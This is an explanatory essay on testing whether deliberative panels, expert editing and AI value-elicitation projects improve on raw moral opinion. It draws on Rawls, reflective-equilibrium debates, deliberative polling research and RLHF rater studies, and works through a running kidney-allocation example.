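# How to judge whether refined collective moral judgments improve on raw opinion

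## Raw opinion, refined outputs and three meanings of improvement

Governments, researchers and, in the last few years, AI companies ask ordinary people moral questions, such as who should get a scarce organ, how a city should treat a minority, or how a chatbot should handle a political argument. Many do not use the first answers they get, but give people briefing papers and time, bring them together with others who disagree, or have staff edit the answers. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls work this way, as do several recent attempts to write rules for AI systems. The organisers believe that the final judgments improve on the initial opinions, but this is hard to check because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to compare either with.

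*Raw opinion* means the answers people give to a moral question without added information, discussion or time. A *refinement process* is any procedure that changes raw opinion before anyone uses it. The *refined output* is what the process produces, which may be a verdict, a vote share, a written statement, a ranking of values, or a set of labels for training an AI system. A *minipublic* is a randomly selected group of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgment.

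Suppose a health service wants to know whether past heavy drinking should lower a patient's priority for a donated kidney. It polls 1,000 people, and 62% say yes. It then recruits a panel of 50, of whom 31 (also 62%) say yes at first. The panel reads a briefing, questions doctors and patients, and talks for two days, after which 22 members (44%) say yes. Is the panel's final judgment better than the initial one, or only different?

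Even the claim that the refined judgment differs from raw opinion needs a check, since people who face the same kidney question twice do not always give the same answer. The totals show a net loss of nine yes votes, but not how many people changed their answers. If nine members went from yes to no and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 256 tries. If fifteen went from yes to no and six from no to yes, the figure is about one in thirteen, and the case for a real shift is much weaker.

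### What a refinement process adds

The simplest addition to raw opinion is information, which need not be about the case itself. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examines how people respond when they learn how a community has already judged a situation, and finds that controversy and group certainty together affect their judgments. Someone who changes their mind on learning that others are certain may have gained evidence or may just be deferring.

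The effect of time is harder to isolate, because people who are given time to think are usually given something to think about as well. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), five computer science graduate students each took a request a user might make of an AI assistant, worked through the considerations behind their preferred answer, and reported whether their ideal answer had changed. Five people are too few to show that reflection improves anything, though they are enough to try out an interface.

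Discussion exposes people to others' reasons and to the social effects of being in a group. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a study of small-group discussion by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, distinguishes these influences. Weighing the merits means considering arguments and evidence with an open mind. Social dynamics are the other influences, such as people seeking approval, avoiding disagreement, and listening more to the confident and well educated. Either can change a vote from yes to no, and the vote total doesn't show which one did.

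A moderator keeps the discussion going, but a mediator, human or machine, also gathers the participants' views and drafts wording the group might accept. Some of the output's content therefore comes from the mediator, who was not asked for an opinion.

Expert editing takes place after the public has given its views. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate chatbot responses to each of a series of prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher or an automated loop proposed changes to the Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

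The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good response, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released in two versions in *CoVal*. The full version keeps every usable criterion, even when criteria contradict each other. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. On new responses, scores from the full version matched the crowd's ordering of a pair 75% of the time, and scores from the core version matched it 76% of the time. This is good evidence that the editing preserved the crowd's preferences, but no evidence that it improved on them. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their pool.

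### Why AI developers want refined judgments

Developers tune most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose between model responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot to score well with that second model. The chatbot therefore learns from poor evidence if the raters' choices don't reliably reflect what people value.

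Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this happens often, above all on contested questions of value. They cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, bore little relation to each other. Many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway; survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people do weigh something, but they form the preference on the spot, so "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

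The labels therefore depend heavily on which raters stay in the pool, but passing the consistency checks doesn't show that those raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check while answering a different question from the one asked.

There are two further complaints about raw labels. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* objects that a preference label records which answer won but not why, and that training on such labels gives a model shallow dispositions instead of the capacity to deliberate that it needs. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, hold that raters reward agreement in the moment although, on reflection, they would want an assistant that is accurate and honest. They do not conclude that panels are the remedy, because they expect that a negotiation among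 people with bad values would endorse those values. They want a fixed floor instead (competence within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness), which developers could check against outside benchmarks. The kidney question seems to lie above any such floor, among the value trade-offs that they leave open.

### Why there is no answer key

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, attribute the lack of an answer key for moral questions to two layers of uncertainty. People are unsure what is right, because reasonable people and rival ethical theories disagree about which reasons count and how much. They are also unsure whether a moral truth exists at all, whether it is the same for everyone, and whether any reliable method could find it. Medical research could in principle establish how long former drinkers live with a transplanted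 kidney, but not how much those years should weigh against a patient's responsibility for the illness, or whether responsibility should count at all.

Benchmark designers usually fill the gap with human labels. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) notes that most tests of moral reasoning in AI models centre on such labels, and asks whether matching the majority label is enough when a model may reach the same verdict on different moral grounds. The problem is worse when judging refinement. If the poll's majority is the answer key, "yes" is correct and the panel is wrong by definition, so the test is circular.

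### Closer to the truth, closer to full consideration, or more legitimate

"Better" can mean closer to a moral truth. The usual argument that a crowd could find such a truth is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. If each of $n$ voters independently picks the correct one of two options with probability $p > 1/2$, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A small panel therefore needs more accurate members than a large poll to be equally reliable. If each person in the kidney poll had a 52% chance of being right, the majority of 1,000 would be right about 89% of the time. To do as well, a panel of 50 would need members who are each right nearly 60% of the time. Two days of learning might achieve that, but nobody can measure $p$ without already knowing the answer. Discussion also breaks the independence that the theorem requires. As Steingrüber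 and Baum add, the theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is one of the things in doubt.

A more modest meaning of improvement is that the refined judgments come closer to what the public itself would think under better conditions, whether or not that is true. This is the rationale of deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Fishkin (2018) and Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling?* describe the steps. Pollsters question a random sample of the population. An advisory committee with members from different sides of the issue prepares briefing materials. The participants then meet for a weekend, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians. Afterwards they answer the original questions again, in confidence. An account on openDemocracy describes a version with an extra questionnaire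 at the start of the weekend, so that organisers can separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of what people read and discussed beforehand.

Stanford counts more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and says the changes represent "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. In the 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. Both changes have the same standing under Fishkin's rationale, so a reader who accepts Stanford's claim has to accept both. Many readers will welcome the first change and dislike the second, but they are then judging the poll by their own moral views.

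Luskin and colleagues make the target exact. A person's *full-consideration* attitude, $A^*$, is the one they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for), the appropriateness of an actual attitude $A$ is

$$\alpha = 1 - |A - A^*|.$$

Suppose a panel member's support for lowering drinkers' priority falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If her full-consideration attitude, $A^*$, is 0.3, her appropriateness rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If $A^*$ is 0.9, the same change lowers her appropriateness from 0.9 to 0.6. Luskin and colleagues say that nobody ever knows $A^*$ and that they only posit its existence.

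So they look for signs of distortion instead. Across 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 pairings of a small group and an issue, they found no strong or routine tendency for groups to converge, move to extremes, or drift towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. The kidney panel would pass the first two checks. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the standard deviation of its answers rises slightly, from 0.485 to 0.496, and the mean crosses the midpoint without nearing an extreme. Passing these checks rules out some explanations that would discredit the change, but it does not locate $A^*$. A panel could still move the wrong way for other reasons, such as a slanted briefing.

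A deeper objection is that people may have no settled views for a process to find. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* holds that values develop as people articulate them. If that is right, two fair and thorough processes could lead the same person to different views, and there would be no fixed end point to get closer to. The assumption that settled views exist seems safest where a disagreement depends on facts, and weakest where people are working out for the first time what they care about.

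The third meaning is legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if those affected have reason to accept it, whether or not it is correct. Steingrüber and Baum describe legitimacy as a political justification that substitutes for the missing theoretical one. Even if nobody can show that a rule is right, its defenders may be able to show that the people who live under it had a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this always works and suggest that a mixture of expert judgment and public input may be needed.

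These aims can conflict. In OpenAI's exercise, the editing plausibly brought an improvement in the second sense but a loss in the third. Participants ranked the responses to each prompt without weighing trade-offs between the principles at stake. The internal reviewers considered issues that participants never saw, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. Participants who had known of those risks might well have agreed with the reviewers, so the edited rules may be closer to what the crowd would think after full consideration than the crowd's own rankings were. But the company had the final say, and nobody took the finished proposals back to the participants. OpenAI lists the missing check and the legitimacy of a heavily automated process among the exercise's limitations.

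The kidney panel has a similar weakness. Its members know more than the poll's respondents, but 950 fewer people had a say. Fishkin and the philosopher Cristina Lafont disagree about whether people outside the panel have reason to accept its verdict.

### Judging alone and judging after discussion

*Street Review* (2025), a study in Montréal, gives reason to doubt that the 62% and 44% compared so far measure the same quantity. Twelve residents, in three groups, scored images of 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity in sessions of about three hours. They scored the images alone first, then discussed their reasons, and then each group gave a collective rating of the same images.

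The two sets of ratings differed. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that some groups reinterpreted a criterion during discussion, attended to different features of the street, or revised their earlier scores, so the group rating was not simply the average of its members' ratings. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that agreement rose on all four criteria but stayed lower for inclusivity than for aesthetics. Twelve people is a small sample, and a collective rating smooths out individual quirks whether or not anyone has learned anything.

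Mushkani argues that separate ratings and group judgments are not interchangeable, because different procedures produce them and they support different justifications. Separate ratings show how opinion is spread, while a group judgment shows what people could defend to one another and comes with reasons and a record of what they still dispute. If the meaning of "inclusive" changed between the two, a higher score afterwards does not measure the same thing as the earlier score.

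The panel's 44% falls between these, since it counts individual votes cast after members had influenced each other. The poll is a much better measure of what the public thinks today, with a margin of error of about three points. The panel is the only evidence of what the public would think after the same two days, but it is weak evidence. With 50 people, its margin of error is about 14 points, so the forecast runs from roughly 30% to 58%, and a majority could still be in favour. The true range is probably wider, because discussion makes the members' votes less independent.

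## When a test of improvement is circular

Suppose the organisers of the kidney panel want to show that its final vote, 44% in favour of lowering drinkers' priority, is better than its first vote of 62%. On the last afternoon they ask the 50 members which vote they trust more, and 46 choose the final one. This doesn't show that the final vote is better, because the members have just spent two days with the organisers' briefing. If its writers slanted it, the slant moved both the vote and the members' opinion of the vote, so the organisers could have got the same result from a good briefing or a bad one.

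A test is *circular* when a process would pass it whether or not the output is better, because of the process itself or because of how someone chose or changed the judges. Tossing a coin to decide whether the panel improved on the poll would be useless but not circular, since the panel would lose half the time and nobody would take the result for evidence. A circular test favours the process almost every time, so people easily mistake it for evidence. A test is *independent* when the process could fail it and could not have settled the result in advance.

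### Definition, influence and selection

A test of improvement is circular when it defines "better" as whatever the process produces. If organisers claim that a panel's verdict is what the public would think on reflection, and their only evidence is the verdict itself, no panel could fail the test. In practice, words such as "informed" or "considered" tend to obscure the circularity, because they describe how people reached a view but also sound like praise for the view. Fishkin's rationale for deliberative polling is not circular in this way, because it includes a falsifiable prediction that a second random sample, treated the same way, would move in the same direction. It would become circular if its supporters refused to count any result against it.

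A test is circular by influence when the process has changed the people who judge it, as in the kidney panel's vote of confidence in itself. This can happen without bad faith, because people who give up a weekend like to think they spent it well, and they may have grown fond of the group. Influence can also be good, since learning is a kind of influence, and a medical student judges X-rays better after training. But the members' approval would be high whether they had learned something or had merely been persuaded.

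A test is circular by selection when the judges count as competent because they agree. The health service sends the panel's verdict to ten ethicists, and three object. The organisers decide the three have misunderstood modern transplant medicine, drop them, and report unanimous support from the other seven. A firm that labels training data does the same if it removes raters who often depart from the majority and then advertises how well its raters agree. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter was different, because a rater with an unpopular but steady view could pass it.

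### Rawls on competent judges

The political philosopher John Rawls faced the selection problem early in his career, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. His model was inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a conclusion. He proposed to find people whose moral judgments deserve some trust, collect the judgments they make under good conditions, and look for principles that would reproduce those judgments.

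Section 2.3 of the paper describes a competent moral judge. The judge needs no more than normal intelligence, since Rawls assumes that moral insight does not belong to the brilliant alone. The judge knows the facts of the case and what a person of average intelligence knows about the world. A competent judge is also reasonable, and so follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for personal bias. Finally, the judge has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, either from experience or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them, and gives each interest as much care as the judge's own.

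The traits on this list don't depend on what the judge concludes, and section 2.4 explains why. Rawls wants to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If judges counted as competent because they applied the principle, the argument would be circular. So he chooses traits that people generally need in order to find things out, and adds habits of imagination that he thinks fair decisions require. He contrasts this with ideologies, which reserve competence for a race, class or institution based on features with no known connection to gaining knowledge.

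By this standard the organisers may not drop three ethicists for objecting, but they may drop a reviewer who never read the case file, provided they would also drop one who approved without reading it. Rawls claims that his traits secure the conditions under which moral insight, if it exists, is most likely to work, not that they guarantee good judgment. Philosophers ought to have most of these traits, but whether they judge better than other people is a question for evidence.

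Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened or stand to gain, so section 2.5 also restricts which judgments count. In a *considered judgment*, the judge feels certain and will neither suffer nor profit from the decision. The judgment concerns a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and follows a careful inquiry in which everyone concerned could present their side. It is also stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have largely decided similar cases the same way.

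The kidney panel inquired carefully, but Rawls would exclude the case as hypothetical if no actual patient's place in the queue depends on the answer, and a vote of 22 to 28 is far from stable. He requires stability because he thinks nobody should have much confidence in a judgment that divides competent people. This seems sensible, but after discarding the judgments on which competent people disagree, Rawls is bound to find agreement among the rest, so nobody can cite that agreement as a sign that the judges are reliable.

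The last condition is that the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously and systematically applying an ethical principle. Rawls intends to test principles against these verdicts, and a principle will fit verdicts that people derived from it. Panels can easily break this condition. If the briefing recommends that kidneys go where they will do the most medical good, and members apply that advice and vote to ignore past drinking, their vote is not evidence for the advice.

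In section 4.3 Rawls gives four reasons for accepting a principle. It fits the considered judgments of competent judges; such judges come to accept it after free criticism and discussion; it settles cases that had been troubling people; and when it conflicts with some considered judgments, people who see the conflict decide that the judgments were mistaken. His example of the fourth reason bears on the kidney question. People often blame others for traits that those people could not have chosen to be without, but frequently withdraw the blame when reminded of the rule against doing so. Some of the panel members who moved from yes to no may have changed their minds about addiction in this way.

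The fourth reason is the riskiest, since it uses the principle under test to reject evidence against that principle. Rawls limits this risk by applying it only to principles that have passed the other three tests. He adds that it is desirable, though not essential, to explain the rejected judgment, for instance by a factual error or a narrow bias. Panel organisers could use the same check. A change of mind is more convincing if they can identify the false belief it corrected, such as one about how long former drinkers live with a new kidney.

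### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

Sometimes following the right process is enough to make the result right. Section 14 of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised edition) separates such cases from others. In *perfect* procedural justice, there is a standard for the right outcome, defined before and independently of the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If equal shares of a cake are fair, one person can cut the cake and take the last piece. In *imperfect* procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, but even a properly conducted trial sometimes fails. In *pure* procedural justice, there is no separate standard, and the outcome is fair because people followed a fair procedure. When people place fair bets voluntarily and nobody cheats, any distribution of the money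 at the end is fair.

Testing a procedure's results is informative only if the procedure is imperfect. The cake could in principle be cut unequally, but if the cutter is skilful and greedy, as Rawls assumes, weighing the slices would reveal nothing new. The bets have no independent standard for a correct result, so an observer can check whether the dice were loaded but not whether the right person won.

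If a minipublic aims at moral truth or at what the public would think after full consideration, it resembles a trial, because its target does not depend on what the panel decides. The analogy is imperfect, since new evidence can expose a wrongful conviction, but no evidence as decisive ever shows that a moral verdict is wrong. If a minipublic aims at legitimacy, it partly resembles a fair bet, because how people reached the decision is part of what gives others reason to accept it. Checking who took part and whether they heard all sides is then a direct test rather than a circular one.

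This defence has a condition. Rawls insists that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people have actually carried it out. Showing that fair bets could have produced a distribution does not make it just. The philosopher Arnon Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, makes a related point against deliberative polls. Fishkin compares these polls with informed consent in medicine. Doctors treating an unconscious patient try to decide as the patient would have, even against the patient's best interests. If they are sure that a Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give one. Perhaps an uninformed public is similar, and a poll shows what it would have chosen if informed.

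Keren replies that when the doctors defer to the patient's values, any harm falls on that same patient. But when an informed majority would not have chosen the best option, following its choice sacrifices some people's interests to other people's values. An actual vote can have authority over those who lose it, but a vote that was never held can at most be evidence of the best decision. Sometimes a consensus of scientists is better evidence. If Keren is right, proving that the kidney panel had found the public's full-consideration opinion would not show that its verdict was legitimate.

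### Reflective equilibrium and its critics

The demand for an independent test leads to a problem that the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described around 200 AD in Book II, section 20 of his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. People need an agreed criterion to settle a dispute about the criterion of truth, but they can't agree on one until they have settled the dispute. The kidney panel's defenders are in this position. They need to know some correct verdicts to tell which panels judge well, but they need a reliable judge to tell which verdicts are correct. Knight gives a modern version of the problem in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, arguing that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so anyone defending such principles has to appeal to human judgment of some kind.

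Philosophers usually stop the regress of justification in one of two ways. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another, so a belief is justified if it fits with the rest of what a person thinks. Two beliefs that support only each other justify nothing, but circular support may be harmless, or even useful, in a large system where each part could have conflicted with the others but doesn't. Rawls makes a similar case in the 1951 paper, pointing out that people test the rules of inductive logic against their everyday judgments of evidence without giving up science as a result.

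Rawls later called the moral version *reflective equilibrium*. Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they agree. In the narrow form, a person finds principles that fit the judgments they already hold, making small corrections to those judgments. In the wide form, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences, and they may give up any judgment.

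The wide form can hide circular reasoning. Suppose I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and I adopt a principle to match. I then support the principle by arguing that people should not be badly off through no choice of their own, and that nobody really chooses anything. If I believe that nobody really chooses anything only because I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, I have counted one conviction twice. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore adds an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to rest on judgments other than those that already support the principle.

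The constraint applies well to panels. Suppose the staff think it cruel to penalise drinkers and, for that reason alone, write in the briefing that heavy drinking is never a choice. The members read the briefing and vote against penalising drinkers. The staff then cite the briefing and the vote in support of the verdict, but both come from the staff's original opinion. If the staff had taken the claim about drinking from medical research that nobody had chosen to suit a moral view, the briefing would have given the verdict some independent support.

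Independence among the parts does not help if the starting points are bad. Richard Brandt, on page 20 of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's moral belief matches its credibility. Making such beliefs consistent could produce a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), sharpened the objection by imagining a person who, calmly and with nothing to gain, judges that killing at random is morally required. Unless the method excludes unjustified judgments from the start, this judgment has the same standing as any other, and a patient enough reasoner may build a system around it. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call the general complaint "garbage in, garbage out."

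It is hard to exclude bad judgments at the outset. Knight describes a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty but isn't confident in it. A rule that admits only confident judgments, as Rawls's does, would exclude the judgments that might have corrected the person's others. A rule that admits only justified judgments needs a theory of justification, and defenders of the method reply that people should settle that theory during reflection, not before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow laboratory procedure and still reach absurd results without discrediting the procedure.

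These are fair defences of reflective equilibrium as a way for a person to think, but much weaker defences of coherence as a test. Michael DePaul, in *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method is the only rational one, but does not try to give Brandt the guarantee of truth he wants. Even if DePaul is right, the fact that a panel's final views fit together is weak evidence that two days of reflection improved on a poll, because two days spent making a shared prejudice more consistent would also make the panel's views fit together. Baumberger and Brun partly concede this, since their version requires enough of the final commitments to have some credibility that does not come from their coherence with the rest. Brandt (1990), in *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, compares Rawls's method with one he prefers, asking which moral system people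 would want for their society if they were fully rational and expected to live a lifetime in it. That question does not rely on anyone's initial moral convictions, but nobody can observe its answer.

### How much a pass can tell us

Since no test of moral judgment is free of moral judgment altogether, it helps to treat circularity as a matter of degree. A test informs only as far as the probability of a pass when the output has improved, $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{improved})$, exceeds the probability of a pass when it has not, $P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not improved})$. If someone starts with an even prior, thinking improvement as likely as not, Bayes' theorem gives their belief after a pass as

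$$P(\text{improved} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{improved})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{improved}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not improved})}.$$

Suppose we test a panel by asking whether its members endorse their own verdict. Panels that improved on raw opinion pass 95% of the time, and panels that didn't pass 90% of the time. If we were 50% confident beforehand that a panel had improved on raw opinion, a pass raises our confidence to 0.95/1.85, or 51.4%. A test that passes 80% of improved panels and 30% of the others would raise it to 0.80/1.10, or 72.7%, even though it fails more of the improved panels. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Every process passes a test that is circular by definition, so the ratio is exactly one and a pass leaves our confidence unchanged.

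Passing more weak tests raises belief slowly. Ten independent passes on the test with the 95% and 90% rates would bring it to about 63%. Ten questions put to the same members after the same briefing are not independent, so passing all ten would raise belief hardly more than passing one.

The formula can't be applied until "improved" is defined, and each of the three meanings gives a different answer. If the aim is moral truth, the panel improved on the poll's majority only if past drinking should not lower a patient's priority. The two rates then describe how the test would turn out if that were true and if it were false, and a test that would turn out the same either way is no use. If the aim is full-consideration opinion, let $S^*$ be the share of the public whose full-consideration answer would be yes. The panel's 44% is nearer to $S^*$ than the poll's 62% if $S^*$ is below 53%, and farther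 away if it is above. If the aim is legitimacy, "improved" means that the people affected have more reason to accept a decision based on the panel than one based on the poll. A test can be strong for one of these aims and worthless for another. Evidence that the panel was drawn by lot and heard all sides counts directly towards legitimacy, but much less towards truth.

Nobody can look up the two rates, but it is sometimes possible to estimate the lower one. An organiser could run a sham process, for example with a deliberately one-sided briefing, and see how often it passes. If its members endorse their verdict as warmly as everyone else does, endorsement is a lenient test. (The organiser would have to tell them afterwards.)

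### Why failures tell more than passes

Failing a lenient test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 95% of processes that improve on raw opinion pass, and so do 90% of those that don't. A failure then cuts the probability that a process is an improvement from 50% to 0.05/0.15, or 33%, while a pass raises it only to about 51%. A process that cannot persuade even its own participants probably doesn't improve on raw opinion.

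Contradictory verdicts can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the kidney panel is run twice with different members, and one panel concludes that past drinking should lower priority while the other concludes that it should not. If there is one right answer, at least one panel is wrong, though an observer can't tell which. The observer would have learned much less if both panels had said no. Two independent runs of a process that reaches the correct verdict 95% of the time agree about 90% of the time, and so do two runs of a process so biased that it reaches the wrong verdict 95% of the time.

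Whether the proviso about one right answer holds depends on the aim. If the aim is full-consideration opinion, the same public has only one $S^*$, so conflicting runs still show that something is wrong, though small panels will also differ by chance. If the aim is legitimacy, conflicting verdicts may not be a problem, since two towns can vote fairly on the same question and decide it differently.

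A single panel can also contradict itself. Keren uses a puzzle known as the discursive dilemma, in which every member is consistent and the majority is not. Here it is with three members of the kidney panel:

| | Responsibility for an illness should count | If responsibility counts, past drinkers should get lower priority | Past drinkers should get lower priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
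| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cal | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, so at least one of its three answers must be wrong. Keren concludes that following an informed majority's decision may mean going against the principles that most of its members hold. The table also shows why organisers of a test should ask about reasons as well as verdicts, since a panel that votes only on the verdict in the last column cannot fail.

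### Asked again, informed, or given the full process

Every test needs something to compare the process with. We cannot tell from the figures alone what caused the kidney panel's fall from 62% to 44%. Some members might have answered differently the second time anyway, the news may have changed in the meantime, and others may have looked the matter up once they knew they would discuss it.

The standard remedy is a randomised experiment with three groups. Researchers recruit everyone in the same way, tell them the same things about what might follow, ask them the kidney question, and then assign them to groups by lot. The first group simply answers the question again at the end. The second gets the briefing and the same access to facts as the third, but doesn't discuss them. The third goes through the full process. Assignment by lot matters because people who volunteer for a weekend of debate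 differ from people who would rather stay at home. For the same reason, researchers should follow up those who drop out, since a panel's average opinion can change just because its least patient members leave.

Suppose all three arms start at 62% and finish at 58%, 48% and 44%. Of the 18 points by which the full process fell, four would have happened anyway, ten came with the information, and only the last four came from discussion and whatever else the weekend involved. The health service may therefore be able to post a booklet instead of holding the weekend event. However, with 50 people in each arm, the last four points could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 20 points either way. To have a good chance of detecting a real four-point gap from the final votes alone, the researchers would need roughly 2,400 people in each arm, and more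 if members of a discussion group influence one another. Adding a questionnaire to the deliberative poll is a cheaper compromise, but without a group that is merely asked again, researchers cannot separate the effect of reading from the effect of time passing.

Comparing the arms shows what caused the change but not whether it was an improvement, so the researchers still have to apply a test of improvement to each arm's output. If outside reviewers, who don't know which arm produced which verdict, rate the answers of people merely asked again as highly as those of the full panel, their ratings give no reason to prefer the panel. If they rate the panel's answers higher, that is some evidence that the panel's answers are better, provided that the reviewers were not just responding to better prose. Two days of discussion may make people more fluent but no wiser, so a fourth arm, in which an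 editor polishes the answers of people merely asked again, would help to distinguish better writing from better judgment.

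## Endorsement by participants after reflection

Organisers who want to know whether a refinement process worked usually begin by asking the participants. Suppose the health service asks the 50 members of the kidney panel whether they endorse the panel's verdict that past drinking should not lower a patient's priority, and 45 say yes. The organisers might then argue as follows.

1. People who have considered a question more are better placed to answer it.
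2. The members have now considered the kidney question more than the poll's respondents have, and more than they themselves had on the first morning.
3. The members endorse the refined verdict.
4. So the refined verdict is better than raw opinion.

John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both prefers. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require already knowing the right answer. It treats the members as judges who know both sides of the comparison, while the poll's respondents know only one.

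More consideration plausibly makes people better judges if it involves learning facts and hearing objections, but time alone isn't enough. Someone who has spent years in a closed sect may have considered its doctrines for longer than outsiders have, and endorse them more strongly, without being a better judge of them. Participants in a weekend assembly of 50 people may also spend some of their time getting along with one another rather than considering the question. Even if they consider it well, their endorsement is evidence that the verdict improves on raw opinion only if they would have been less likely to endorse one that didn't.

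### The verdict, the process and the changed mind

Only 28 of the 50 members voted for the verdict, so at least 17 of the 45 who endorse it voted against it. Those 17 probably mean that the weekend was a fair way to decide, or that a minority should accept the majority's view, since they can hardly mean that the verdict is correct.

A member can endorse the verdict ("this is the right answer"), the process ("this was a good way to reach one") or a change of mind ("my first opinion was wrong"), and a single question about endorsement mixes these together. Approval of the process bears mainly on legitimacy. Only a member who changed sides can directly compare a raw opinion with a refined one, so if nine members of a panel changed sides, only those nine can make the comparison.

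Most surveys of participants cover the process, and the answers are nearly always favourable. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, 20 to 24 citizens spend four or five days studying an upcoming state or city ballot measure, question campaigners and experts, and write a statement for other voters. Knobloch and Gastil (2022), in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, analysed surveys of 318 panellists from fifteen of these reviews, held between 2010 and 2018. On five-point scales, panellists' satisfaction averaged 4.49, and their rating of whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision averaged 4.65.

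Panellists who thought the review had weighed the arguments well and treated people respectfully were more satisfied. Together with party and gender, these two ratings explained 38% of the variation in satisfaction but only about 1% of the variation in how far panellists' opinions had moved. Ratings of the process therefore barely predict whether it changed someone's mind. The measure of opinion change is also unreliable, because the organisers did not want panellists to take sides early. In all but the five reviews of 2014, the researchers waited until the end to ask panellists what they had thought at the start.

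Participants can judge some aspects of a deliberation better than others. Knobloch and Gastil argue that participants may know better than any expert whether others treated them with respect. But laboratory groups often fail to discuss information that only one member has, and the other members can't notice the omission. Participants also apply different standards. In an earlier study that Knobloch and Gastil cite, participants of colour rated a deliberation more highly than white participants did, because they more readily compared it with settings that gave them less of a hearing. In another, participants' ratings of a discussion's quality were associated with convergence in their views, but experts' ratings were not, so participants may partly be rating how pleasant it was to agree.

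### Interviews, values cards and "wiser than" votes

In 2023, Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, a project that invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The site identifies statements that have support across groups that otherwise vote differently. Anthropic turned these into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge possible responses during training. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain that the statements were a jumble of policies, goals and vague hopes, such as "The AI should be fun", and that nothing determines which statement applies in a given situation.

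Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with an interview. Each participant chose one of three hard requests that a chatbot might receive: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 asked what the chatbot should consider when it replies. If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked for a personal story, or asked whom they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It condensed the answers into a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% of them ended up with one. The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

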